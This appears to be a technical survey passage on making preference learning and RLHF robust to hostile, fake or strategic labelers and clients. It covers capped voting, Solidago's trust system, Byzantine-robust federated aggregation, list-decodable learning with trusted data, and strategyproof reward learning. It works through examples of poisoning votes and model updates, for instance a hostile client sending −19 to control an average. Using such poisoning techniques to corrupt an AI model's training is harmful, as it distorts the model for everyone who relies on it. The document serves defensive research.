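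They also added simulated attackers to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The new method had smaller errors for most types of attack and most proportions of hostile voters, though the estimated ranking improved little because several kinds of sushi had similar scores. They used complete rankings because most preference datasets don't identify voters, and the method needs each voter to compare one item with many others. A developer using the method would have to plan the labeling to collect this data.

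Even when every vote is honest, an adversary can distort a ranking by influencing which pairs people compare. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (2026) points out that extra comparisons can make spectral methods less accurate, but shows that Rank Centrality keeps its usual accuracy under this weaker attack if the pairs remain well enough connected.

### A cap on what one person can change

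When there are many more items than people can rate, an honest majority overall doesn't guarantee an honest majority on each item. If only one person has rated a video, the median score is that person's rating. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore limit how much each voter can change any item's score. A voting method is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter's ratings changes every item's score by at most L, so F hostile voters can move a score by at most F · L, even if nobody else has rated the item.

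Neither the mean nor the median has this property, but a small change to the median is enough to provide it. The ordinary median is the value z with the smallest total distance from the reported scores. The regularised median adds a pull towards zero, and minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − score|.

Suppose L = 0.1. If one person scores an item 3, the result is 0.1. If ten people do, the result is 1, and it takes 30 people to reach 3. A lone attacker has very little influence, but so does an honest person who is the first to rate a good video.

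People also use rating scales differently, and a rater who sees only good items may score them as though some were bad. Allouah and colleagues give an example with four items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2. One group rates the first three as −3, −2 and 0, and another rates the last three as 0, 4 and 6. Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 1/3, 1 and 0, 2/3, 1. Averaging these item by item would put the middle two items four times as far apart as the first two or the last two, when their true scores are only twice as far apart.

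Their algorithm, Mehestan, adjusts scores using the items people have in common. Here both groups put a gap of 2/3 between the two shared items, so neither needs further stretching, but the second group scores both items 1/3 lower. Raising the second group's scores by 1/3 gives combined scores of 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3, which have the right proportions. Since hostile raters could distort these adjustments too, Mehestan caps each person's effect on both the adjustments and the final scores.

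If everyone agrees on the true scores, Mehestan recovers them up to a choice of scale under two conditions. Any two people must have rated at least two of the same items, with each person giving those two items different scores, and each item must have enough raters. The number of raters known to be enough is proportional to 1/L, so it grows as the cap gets stricter. In the four-item example with L = 0.1, it is about 1,280 per item. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no capped method could recover preferences that only a majority shares.

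Simulations of Mehestan used 150 voters and 300 items, with each honest voter rating about 8% of the items. A cap of L = 0.1 made the results slightly less accurate when everyone was honest and considerably more accurate when some voters were hostile. With very few ratings, Mehestan did worse than stretching everyone's scores and taking medians, because too few people had rated the same items.

### One attacker with many accounts

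A cap on each voter's influence is in practice a cap on each account's influence. With L = 0.1, an attacker needs only 30 accounts to move a video's score by 3. A rule that relies on an honest majority fails in the same way, since an attacker who can open accounts freely can always become the majority. Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

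Linking accounts to people therefore requires some evidence from outside the votes. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts from email addresses. The system runs Tournesol, a website where people choose which of two YouTube videos they would recommend more widely. By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made about 190,000 comparisons among over 35,000 videos, so each video appeared in only about 11 comparisons on average.

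Solidago works in six steps:

1. It gives each account a trust score between 0 and 1.
2. It turns trust into voting rights on each video.
3. It fits scores to each user's comparisons with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that also uses the strength of each preference.
4. It puts users on a common scale with an adapted Mehestan, using up to 100 active and sufficiently trusted users as the reference.
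5. It combines their scores with a capped rule like the regularised median.
6. It converts the results to a scale from −100 to 100.

An account gets full trust, which is 1, if its owner confirms an email address at a domain where it is hard to open many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's but not a free email service's. Other users gain trust when trusted users vouch for them. A user with full trust who vouches for v people passes 0.8 / (5 + v) to each, so one person gets 0.13 and ten people get 0.053 each. The total never exceeds 0.8. The people vouched for can then vouch for others, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the whole network, so a verified user who is hostile, or whom an attacker has fooled, can add no more trust than four verified accounts have.

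Accounts without trust still get a small vote. On each video, the extra voting rights for such accounts can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of the people who rated it. If 50 fully trusted users and 1,000 fake accounts publicly rate a video, the fake accounts get 7 votes between them. If no trusted user has rated it, they get 2. With Tournesol's cap of L = 0.1, those 2 votes can raise the displayed score from 0 to at most about 20.

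Step 5 aims for roughly the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the median, so a video that half the community loves and half hates gets a low score. This favours consensus, but it also lets people with little more than 20% of the voting rights keep a video's score low.

Hoang and colleagues simulated untrustworthy users who held the opposite of the honest users' shared preferences and vouched for one another. With a strict cap, the final scores stayed positively correlated with the true ones, apparently even when most users were untrustworthy. This doesn't contradict the one-half limit, because the system had outside information about whom to trust. When most users were trustworthy, a looser cap gave more accurate scores. But the simulation assumed that every verified user was trustworthy and that honest users vouched only for each other. A real attacker would try to break both assumptions,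 for example by obtaining many email addresses at an accepted domain.

### Combining model updates

In federated learning, people's data stay on their own devices or servers. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of a shared model and sends back the parameter changes, called an update. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to private preferences. Each client trains a model to pick the better of two answers, and a server averages these models. The averaged model then labels new pairs of answers for DPO. A second version groups clients with similar preferences, trains one model per group and takes their majority vote.

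Both versions use plain averaging, which one hostile client can control. Suppose nine of ten clients each send +1 to raise a parameter by 1, and the tenth wants to lower it by 1. The tenth sends −19, and the average is (9 − 19) / 10 = −1. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that this attack works against every weighted average that gives the attacker nonzero weight. Grouping clients may not help much, since the server forms the groups from losses that the clients themselves report.

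Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, chooses one update when at most f of n clients are hostile. It gives each update a score equal to the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, and adopts the update with the lowest score. Krum leaves out the more distant updates because choosing the update closest to all the others would stop a single attacker but not two. One could send an extreme update that moves the centre of all the updates far away, and the other could send that centre.

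Applied to the seven scores above, with f = 2, Krum uses the three nearest neighbours. When the hostile scores are both 0, the lowest sum belongs to 58, whose neighbours are 60, 61 and 50:

2² + 3² + 8² = 77.

But if both attackers report 50, matching the lowest honest score, three scores are identical. Each has a sum of 0 + 0 + 8² = 64, so the attackers get Krum to pick 50.

Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 clients to withstand f attackers, so withstanding one attacker takes at least five clients. It also requires honest updates to be independent draws from a single distribution with little spread. With seven clients, two of them attackers, an honest update's typical distance from the true average must be less than about 14% of that average's length. MultiKrum, a popular variant, averages several of the best-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine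 Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, study it together with a trimmed mean of each parameter. With m clients, n data points from each and a hostile share α, no method can make the error smaller than order

α/√n + 1/√(nm).

The trimmed mean reaches this limit for well-behaved loss functions, up to logarithmic factors, and the median does too if n is at least about as large as m. As with Qiao and Valiant's batches, more data from each client reduces the harm hostile clients can do. But Yin and colleagues assume that every honest client draws data from the same distribution.

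Preferences often violate the assumption that honest participants give similar inputs. Suppose three honest communities each want one change to a model, and each change affects a different parameter. Two of the three communities leave each parameter alone, so the coordinate-wise median makes no changes. Krum would adopt one community's change and ignore the others. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) explains that no meaningful guarantee is possible without a limit on how much honest clients differ.

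Some systems reduce those differences before combining the updates. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing such defences, includes a method that averages each update with its nearest neighbours. This should help when honest updates differ mainly by chance, but it can blend a rare preference into the common ones.

*FUSE* (2026) measured how often defences reject honest clients in a form of federated learning that gives extra weight to clients for whom the model works badly. A filter based on the size of updates caught 61 to 69% of hostile submissions but rejected 22 to 36% of submissions from the worst-served fifth of honest clients, and 92% under the worst attack. The paper's own filter rejected at most 10% of that group's submissions and caught at least 86% of the hostile ones. How often a defence rejects honest clients therefore depends a good deal on the method.

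Rejecting a hostile client also means losing its honest data, and no filter can avoid that loss. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which studies small groups of hospitals, separates this loss from the damage done by the attack. If a large hospital turns hostile, the model may get worse simply because that hospital's patient records are gone.

All these defences look for unusual updates, so a careful attacker can evade them by sending updates that look ordinary. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that keep a model's overall accuracy almost unchanged while making it less fair. Its defence scores each update for fairness directly, which works only if the developer knows what the attacker wants to damage.

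### Sincere minorities and coordinated attacks

The main objection to these methods is that a sincere minority and coordinated attackers can send identical updates. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar restate this objection in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (November 2026). They compare a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation, and conclude that no existing method can handle this case.

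Suppose 15 of 100 clinics send updates that make a model's outputs more sceptical of hospitals. Those 15 may be reporting what their patients think, or one company may control them all. A rule that uses only the updates must produce the same model either way. So if 15 attackers can't change the result when the other 85 clinics agree, 15 sincere clinics can't change it either. Knowing that most clinics are honest doesn't help determine whether these 15 are.

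The objection is awkward for Jiang and colleagues, who favour distributed training partly because it could include people whom central datasets neglect. Their examples are a rural hospital in Kenya and a legal clinic in Bangladesh. A robust rule is especially likely to discard updates from clients like these.

One proposal is to recruit a few trusted clients and reject updates that are much larger than theirs or point in a very different direction. *FedGuard* (2025) describes a related defence in which the server compares clients' models using a small, clean dataset. Either approach can stop crude attacks, but if the trusted clients all come from the majority, the minority would look hostile. An attacker could also stay just within the permitted limits.

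Another proposal is to test whether an update produces acceptable preferences on prompts where safe behaviour is already known. As with test questions for labelers, an attacker could pass by behaving well on those prompts and lying only about disputed questions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that both proposals make attacks harder but do not solve the underlying problem.

They also suggest defining honest disagreement statistically. The learner would assume that every honest client's preferences lie within a certain distance of a shared starting point, and treat clients outside it as hostile. This would give developers a clear rule, but someone has to choose the distance. A smaller distance excludes more attackers but also more sincere minorities, and developers can't tell from the updates alone which distance is right. Their experiments concern other problems and include no hostile clients,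 so there is no evidence yet for any of these proposals.

Developers could instead train separate models, or separate parts of one model, for groups with different preferences. The 15 clinics would get a model that reflects their views, and the other 85 would be unaffected. If the 15 were hostile, they would mostly harm their own model. But an attacker who joined a sincere clinic's group could still harm that clinic's patients. Jiang and colleagues also leave open how to enforce common safety rules across such models.

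Capping each participant's influence avoids the need to judge sincerity. The 15 clinics would get 15 participants' worth of influence whatever their motives, which is fair if they are sincere and limits the damage if they are not. But the cap depends on the 15 participants being independent. Identity checks might reveal that one company had opened all 15 accounts, but not that it was paying 15 real clinics.

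## Learning when most sources may be hostile

A cap on each person's influence isn't enough if most of the people are hostile. When the honest share, α, is one half or less, no learner can be sure of finding the right reward from votes alone, as the ten-labeler example showed. But a learner can still produce a short list of candidate rewards, at least one of which is close to the truth, and use a small amount of trusted data to choose from that list.

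### Why the list grows as the honest share shrinks

Suppose 100 labelers compare answers that differ in length and tone, and the learner knows only that at least 25 of them are honest. The labelers split into four groups of 25, which consistently prefer short polite, short blunt, long polite and long blunt answers. Any one of these groups could be the honest one, with the other three working against it, so the learner needs a list of four candidate rewards to be sure of including the right one. That is 1/α entries, where α is the fraction of labelers known to be honest. If only 10% were honest, attackers could form nine false groups and the list would need ten entries. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) makes the same point about data in general, which can contain 1/α widely separated clusters, any of which could be genuine.

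The list doesn't have to be much longer than 1/α, because every candidate needs enough supporters. A fifth reward in the example would also need 25 labelers, but all 100 already support one of the first four. With noisy data the groups overlap, but a similar argument works. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) sketch it in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* for data that follow a bell curve around an unknown centre. If the candidate centres are far enough apart, at least half of the data that each candidate would produce lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Each candidate therefore needs at least α/2 of the whole dataset to itself, so there can be at most 2/α candidates, or eight when α is a quarter.

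The list is also useful if nobody is hostile. The four groups could be communities with different tastes, and *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) points out that each true cluster is then an equally valid answer. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) suggests holding back some of each person's data and checking which candidate predicts it best. A developer who trained separate models for different groups, as suggested earlier, could use this check to match people to models.

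### Choosing from the list with trusted data

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies both goals. In list-decodable learning, which Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, an efficient algorithm returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one is within a stated error of the truth. In semi-verified learning, the learner has n data points, and an unknown share α of them come from the honest distribution. The rest may be anything, including data that an attacker chose after seeing the honest points. The learner also has k points verified to come from the honest distribution.

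An algorithm for either goal can be turned into one for the other. Given m candidates, a number of verified points proportional to log m should be enough to choose between them. In the example, one trusted vote on two answers that differ only in length eliminates two of the four rewards, and a second on two answers that differ only in tone leaves one. Conversely, a learner without trusted data can take an algorithm that needs k verified points and run it on many random sets of k untrusted points. With α = 1/4 and k = 3, about one set in 64 contains only honest points, so a list of a few hundred candidates produced this way very probably includes a good one.

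The main theorem covers problems where the learner looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. Instead of fitting one set of parameters to all the data, the algorithm gives every data point its own set and requires all of them to lie inside a small ellipse. Hostile points can then influence the honest points' parameters only by changing the shape of the ellipse, and any that change it a lot stand out, so the algorithm removes them. The final ellipse contains parameters whose expected loss on honest data exceeds the minimum by at most the order of

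S · r / √α,

where S measures how much the honest points' gradients vary and r is the radius of the space of possible parameters. For some kinds of loss, a single verified point is enough to choose good parameters from the ellipse.

If every point's loss curves upwards at a rate of at least κ in all directions, as squared error does when estimating an average, the learner can reduce the ellipse to a list. For any c up to 1/2, the list has at most 1 / ((1 − c)α) candidates, and the best of them is within the order of

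(S/κ) · √(log(2/α) / (αc))

of the true parameters. With α = 1/4, setting c = 0.5 allows eight candidates and c = 0.1 allows four, but the error bound is more than twice as large with four. When the learner is estimating an average, the bound doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. If labelers stated how much weight they gave to each of 1,000 features, the bound would be the same as for ten features, as long as there were at least about 4,000 labelers.

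Preference votes are harder because the Bradley-Terry loss is a logistic loss, which flattens out, so the theorem about lists doesn't apply to it directly. Charikar and colleagues apply the ellipse theorem to a linear classifier with logistic loss, which has the same form as a reward model that is linear in an answer's features. They call the bound "essentially vacuous". With α = 1/4 and all constants set to 1, it allows a loss up to 2 above the minimum, while a reward model that scores every answer zero has a loss of only ln 2, or about 0.69.

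### Finding the best items with an unreliable crowd

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives a guarantee closer to practical labeling. In its setting, an organiser has n items, such as written answers, and n raters. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1. An unknown share α of the raters are reliable, meaning their ratings match the organiser's on average and their errors are independent. The others may collude, and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The organiser wants the best share β of the items, for instance the top 10%, and accepts a set whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best set.

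With 99% probability, the organiser can find such a set if each rater judges on the order of

1 / (β · α³ · ε⁴)

randomly chosen items and the organiser judges on the order of

log(1 / (αβε)) / (β · ε²).

Neither number depends on n, so a crowd of a million requires no more work from each rater, or from the organiser, than a crowd of a hundred thousand. But if there are more items than raters, the work per rater grows in proportion to the ratio of items to raters, because someone has to rate every item.

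The work may not grow with the crowd, but it can be enormous. The table sets all constants to 1.

| Reliable share α | Best share β | Accuracy ε | Ratings per rater | Organiser's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2 | 10,000 | 150 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.2 | 80,000 | 180 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.1 | 1.3 million | 880 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.1 | 6.4 million | 6,000 |

Halving the reliable share multiplies each rater's work by eight but barely affects the organiser's. Halving ε multiplies each rater's work by 16. Steinhardt and colleagues think the requirement for raters is probably much higher than necessary. They hope to lower it to the order of log(1/α) / (min(α, β) · ε²), which would reduce each rater's work from 6.4 million to about 1,400. The organiser's work is already close to the minimum, at least when α is no larger than β.

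The method has five steps:

1. Give each rater a random selection of items to rate.
2. For every rater, estimate which items they would put in the top share β if they rated everything, on the assumption that these top lists follow only a few common patterns.
3. After the crowd has finished, have the organiser rate some randomly chosen items.
4. Score each rater's top list by how highly the organiser rated the items on it.
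5. Average the best-scoring share α of the lists, and convert the average into a single set of items.

The learner relies on the assumption about common patterns because it can't directly compare two raters who each see a few items out of 100,000 and will hardly ever have rated the same one. But all the reliable raters have similar top lists, and at most 1/α separate groups can be as large as theirs. The limit on each top list's length also blocks an attack. Without it, when only 10% of items are good, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of all items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave top marks to a tenth.

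The organiser's own ratings distinguish the reliable group from the hostile ones. Without them, hostile raters could copy the reliable raters' scores but shuffle which items they apply to, and the groups would be indistinguishable, as in the ten-labeler problem. The organiser's ratings replace assumptions such as Ilagan's that most messages are safe.

The guarantee holds even if reliable raters are fairly inaccurate. If the organiser calls each item good or bad and a reliable rater agrees only 60% of the time, the limit on lost quality triples. The number of ratings needed from each rater grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, so bringing the limit back down would take 81 times as many.

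### Removing hostile labelers with a few expert answers

The organiser above gets a selection of existing items, but a classifier can also judge new ones, for instance by deciding whether a message is safe. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) shows how to train such a classifier when a fraction α of labelers are always right and the rest may do anything.

Suppose 30 of 100 labelers are always right. If more than 70 labelers agree on a message, they include at least one of the 30, so their answer is correct. Otherwise, at least 30 labelers are wrong, and an expert's answer shows which ones. Removing them leaves at most 70 people, 30 of them reliable. A second disagreement of this kind would leave at most 10 hostile labelers, and the majority would be right from then on. Hostile labelers can avoid removal only by answering correctly, which helps the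 learner.

The full algorithm queries random samples of labelers, so it needs a wider margin of agreement. It uses at most 2/α expert answers, however large the dataset, and only one when about 40% of labelers are always right. Each labeler answers a number of questions proportional to 1/α.

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, allow honest labelers to make mistakes. An expert's answer then removes some honest labelers too, but the honest share of those who remain still rises if honest labelers' error rate on every item is below α/16. The number of expert answers again doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Their method works even when 80% of labelers are hostile, but the honest 20% must then be wrong less than 1.25% of the time on every item.

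That limit rules out most preference data. Zeng and Shen also have a version in which workers say which of two items is more likely to belong to a category, and the same kind of limit applies to every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, honest people choose the worse answer less than 1.25% of the time only if the two rewards differ by more than 4.4. The difference was 1.1 in the earlier examples, where honest labelers preferred the better answer 75% of the time.

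### Very small honest shares

An even smaller honest share can be enough if the crowd is large. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, study raters who each judge r items out of n as good or bad. Honest raters are wrong with probability p. The learner can recover nearly all the true values, with the help of a fixed number of verified ones, if

α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

When each rater judges ten items without error, an honest share above 1 in 1,024 is enough. With an error rate of 25%, the share must be above 1 in 58.

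When the fraction of honest raters is exactly at the threshold, attackers can make the data useless. Suppose each rater judges two items, both good, and a quarter of the raters are honest and never wrong. The honest raters answer "good, good". If the others split equally between "good, bad", "bad, good" and "bad, bad", all four combinations are equally common, and the ratings contain no information about which items are good.

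The theorem requires on the order of n^r raters, so that enough people judge every combination of r items for the learner to compare their answers. With n = 100 items, that is a million raters if each judges three items, but 10^20 if each judges ten. The number of verified values doesn't depend on n, but in the theorem's fast version it grows with 4^r.

Results on linear regression apply to numerical ratings if an honest person's rating is a weighted sum of an item's features plus random error. Learning the weights then means learning a linear reward. Each person supplies a batch of ratings, and most batches may be false. The algorithm from Das and colleagues needs somewhat more than 1/α ratings per person and returns at most 4/α² candidates, or 64 for α = 1/4. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm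 that reduces the list to the order of 1/α and needs far fewer ratings per person, but requires stronger assumptions about how the features vary. The paper also cites evidence that no efficient algorithm exists if each person supplies only one rating.

### How accurate a short list can be

A list that contains one vaguely correct answer isn't worth much. For averages of data that follow a bell curve, earlier algorithms produced lists whose best candidate could be off by about √log(1/α) standard deviations, and no list of length polynomial in 1/α can avoid an error of that size. Chen, Compton and colleagues proved in 2025 that a longer list can be as accurate as the learner likes. For an error of ε standard deviations, the necessary and sufficient length is

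L = exp(Θ(log²(1/α) / ε²)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. About log L / ε² trusted points are then enough to find a candidate with an error of ε.

With α = 1/4 and the constants set to 1, reducing the error to half a standard deviation takes a list of about 2,200 candidates and 31 trusted points. Estimating an average in 1,000 dimensions that accurately from trusted data alone would take about 4,000 points, so the untrusted data greatly reduce the number of trusted points needed, even though three quarters of the untrusted data may be false. But reducing the error to a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 10^83 candidates, more than any computer could list.

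### Trusted judgments about values

None of these theorems covers a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on votes from a mostly hostile crowd. Applying them to reward inference is an extrapolation, and whether it works depends largely on the trusted data.

Recent methods for reward models use small trusted sets, but against milder problems than a hostile majority. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, train on ratings of single answers, such as likes. They use a few clean labels to estimate, for each answer, the probability that it would be marked bad if it were good and the probability that it would be marked good if it were bad, and then correct the training loss. Their theorems assume that these two probabilities add up to less than 1. If 70% of labelers reversed every label and the rest were always right, each probability would be 0.7 and the sum would be 1.4. *CleanRM* suggests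 getting clean labels from expert audits or by having several people label the same answer, but with a hostile majority, repeated labeling would only confirm the false label.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a way to look for biased labels by estimating how each label affects a model's performance on a small curated set. In one test, the researchers flipped labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons and searched for bias toward flattery using 171 curated examples. They chose examples that were helpful without flattery, so a developer using this method would have to know which bias to look for.

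*How Humans Help LLMs* explains that comparing labelers with an expert works poorly for questions of value because these often have no correct answer. The paper proposes checking whether each person gives the same answer when asked again. It could also be sensible to test the trusted judges this way, since they may make up answers on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labelers do.

Even stable trusted judgments may not identify the right reward. In the theorems, the verified data come from the honest distribution by definition, and in the crowdsourcing result the organiser's own ratings define quality. If the four groups of labelers in the first example are all sincere, trusted judgments can't show which group is right. The learner will select the group that most resembles whoever supplied those judgments. If the developer's staff like short, blunt answers, the learner will choose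 the reward that favors them and treat the other 75 labelers as unreliable.

For some purposes this is an advantage. Meister and Valiant propose hiring a few students to rate some products, then using their ratings to learn what students in general prefer from a large survey that didn't record who was a student. It also makes the choice of values easier to inspect, because outsiders could read and dispute 200 trusted judgments one by one, but not a million votes. Solidago, the voting system described earlier, similarly starts from verified email domains, but it uses them to decide which people to trust and doesn't check their judgments.

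The organiser has to keep the checked items secret, as with test questions for labelers. Suppose a hostile group votes like the honest one except on 10% of items. If nobody makes mistakes, 44 randomly chosen checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of those items. But if the group knows the 44 items in advance, it can answer them all honestly, and its reward will fit the trusted data as well as the true reward does. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this by having the organiser choose and rate items only after the crowd has finished. A developer who collects votes continually would need new checks for each round.

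Secret checks still allow a narrow attack, because the guarantee covers only average quality. If the organiser selects 10,000 answers and accepts an average loss of 0.01, the set may include 100 worthless answers in place of perfect ones, and all 100 could be about the same medicine.

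## Labelers who misreport to get their own way

Trusted answers and limits on influence defend against people who want the learner to fail. A strategic labeler only wants the result to suit them, and misreports when that helps. A developer may therefore be able to remove the reason to lie by combining votes so that honest voting is each labeler's best choice.

A method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is ε-strategyproof if misreporting can increase a labeler's own reward by at most ε. Averaging is not strategyproof. In the earlier example, a labeler who thinks an answer deserves 60 and expects two scores of 40 can raise the average from about 47 to 60 by reporting 100. If the developer used the median, the result would be 40 whatever this labeler reported. More generally, a labeler whose true score is above the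 median can't raise the median by exaggerating, and reporting a lower score can only reduce it or leave it unchanged.

### Three labelers and three policies

Taking a median requires options that lie along a line, as scores do. Policies often have no such order. For example, three labelers might rank three policies, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B.

The developer could let each labeler vote for one policy and use labeler 1's vote to break a three-way tie. If everyone votes honestly, A wins, which is labeler 2's last choice. Labeler 2 does better by voting for C, which then wins two votes to one.

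The developer could instead put A against B, and then the winner against C. With honest votes, A beats B and C beats A, so labeler 1 gets their last choice. If labeler 1 votes for B in the first round, B beats A and then beats C.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may rank the options in any order, a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible results is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite always wins. To prevent misreporting, the developer could follow labeler 1 every time, or drop policy C in advance and take a majority vote between A and B, since nobody gains by lying when there are only two options. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) notes that requiring a rule to withstand manipulation by groups as well as individuals again leaves only dictatorship.

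Ordinary RLHF has the same weakness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, which ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Suppose three labelers rank three answers A-B-C, two rank them B-A-C, and everyone compares every pair. A wins eight comparisons and B wins seven. If the two who prefer B falsely claim that C is better than A, A's total drops to six and B comes first.

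### One labeler against ten

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much harm labelers can do by misreporting their preferences. Each of k labelers has their own true reward, a weighted sum of an answer's features, and votes on n fixed pairs of answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. A strategic labeler chooses false weights and votes as a person with those weights would. The learner knows who cast each vote and looks for the policy with the highest welfare, defined as the average of all labelers' true rewards, with strategic labelers counted equally.

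Although labelers only vote, they can exaggerate a preference by voting more consistently than they would if they were honest. A labeler can fake a large weight on a feature by almost always picking the answer with more of it.

In an example from the paper, each labeler cares about only one feature, say detail for labeler 1 and warmth for labeler 2, with a weight of 1. One answer has 0.5 of each feature, and the other has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The balanced answer wins because it has the higher total reward, 1 to 0.75. But if labeler 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the balanced answer's total falls to 0.5 and the detailed answer wins. Labeler 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

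Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which a single labeler ruins the result by exaggerating the weight of a feature that nobody cares about. Here is a version with eleven labelers, where each labeler's weights can have a combined length of up to 10. Ten labelers care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 1. The eleventh gives a weight of 1 to praise for a certain company. One answer scores 0.990 on accuracy, and the other scores 0.1 on praise and 0.995 on its use of semicolons.

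If every labeler votes honestly, the accurate answer wins by 9.9 to 0.1. If the eleventh labeler instead votes as though only semicolons mattered, with a weight of 10, the learner picks the answer full of semicolons by 9.95 to 9.90. The labelers' total true reward falls from 9.9 to 0.1, while the labeler who lied gains only 0.1.

This attack depends on the ten honest labelers using only a tenth of the weight available to them. A learner could block it by rescaling everyone's weights to the same length. But the lie about warmth would still work after rescaling, with the detailed answer winning by 0.53 to 0.50.

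### The 1/k bound

A developer who insists on full strategyproofness may have to give up almost all of the achievable welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this by turning an election into an RLHF problem. They give each policy its own feature, so a labeler's weight on that feature is how much they value the policy. Each labeler values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost 0. Any RLHF method then works as a voting rule, which is strategyproof if the method is. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeler or have only two possible outcomes.

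Suppose there are ten labelers and the method always follows labeler 1, who ranks A first and B second. The other nine rank B first and A last. The method picks A, which gives a total reward of 1, while B would give almost 10. If the method can only choose between two fixed policies, in some cases everybody values both at almost nothing.

Randomness doesn't help. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules that follow one voter and rules that choose between two fixed options. Suppose each of the ten labelers values a different favourite at 1, the same second choice at almost 1, and everything else at about 0. Following a randomly drawn labeler gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost 10.

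With k labelers, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or 10% with ten labelers and 1% with a hundred. Collecting more votes doesn't change this. Following a randomly drawn labeler reaches 1/k if no reward is negative, because each labeler has a one in k chance of getting their favourite policy.

### A separate vote on every question

The proof of the 1/k bound uses a single choice among many policies, but a deployed model answers many different questions. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where each question has two possible answers and the learner can hold a separate vote on each question. They prove that this voting is strategyproof if rewards are linear in known features and an extra vote for an answer never makes the model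 less likely to give it. One such rule is to answer each question as a randomly drawn labeler would. They also show that one ordinary set of model parameters can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

A separate vote on every question ignores how strongly people feel. If 90 people each gain 1 from an answer and ten people each lose 10, the answer does more harm than good, but the lottery picks it 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when people can lose as well as gain, the lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. The loss was limited for real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, where such lopsided conflicts did not arise. But some of the 2,387 people who judged the language model answers would have been better off with a model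 that chose at random.

They also find that RLHF itself is strategyproof under three conditions. Labelers must always vote for the answer they like better, the deployed model must face the same mix of questions as the labelers, and the model must sample its answers in proportion to the fitted probabilities. The Borda example breaks the last condition because the developer picks one winner from three answers.

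### The pessimistic median

To avoid the 1/k bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept approximate strategyproofness and restrict the set of possible policies. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each labeler's votes.
2. Draw a confidence region around each labeler's weights, which is smaller the more votes they cast.
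3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's region and take the median weight for each feature. Collect the results of every possible pick.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would earn under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In the example with eleven labelers and many votes, the median weight is 1 for accuracy and 0 for both praise and semicolons, so the accurate answer wins no matter what the eleventh labeler reports.

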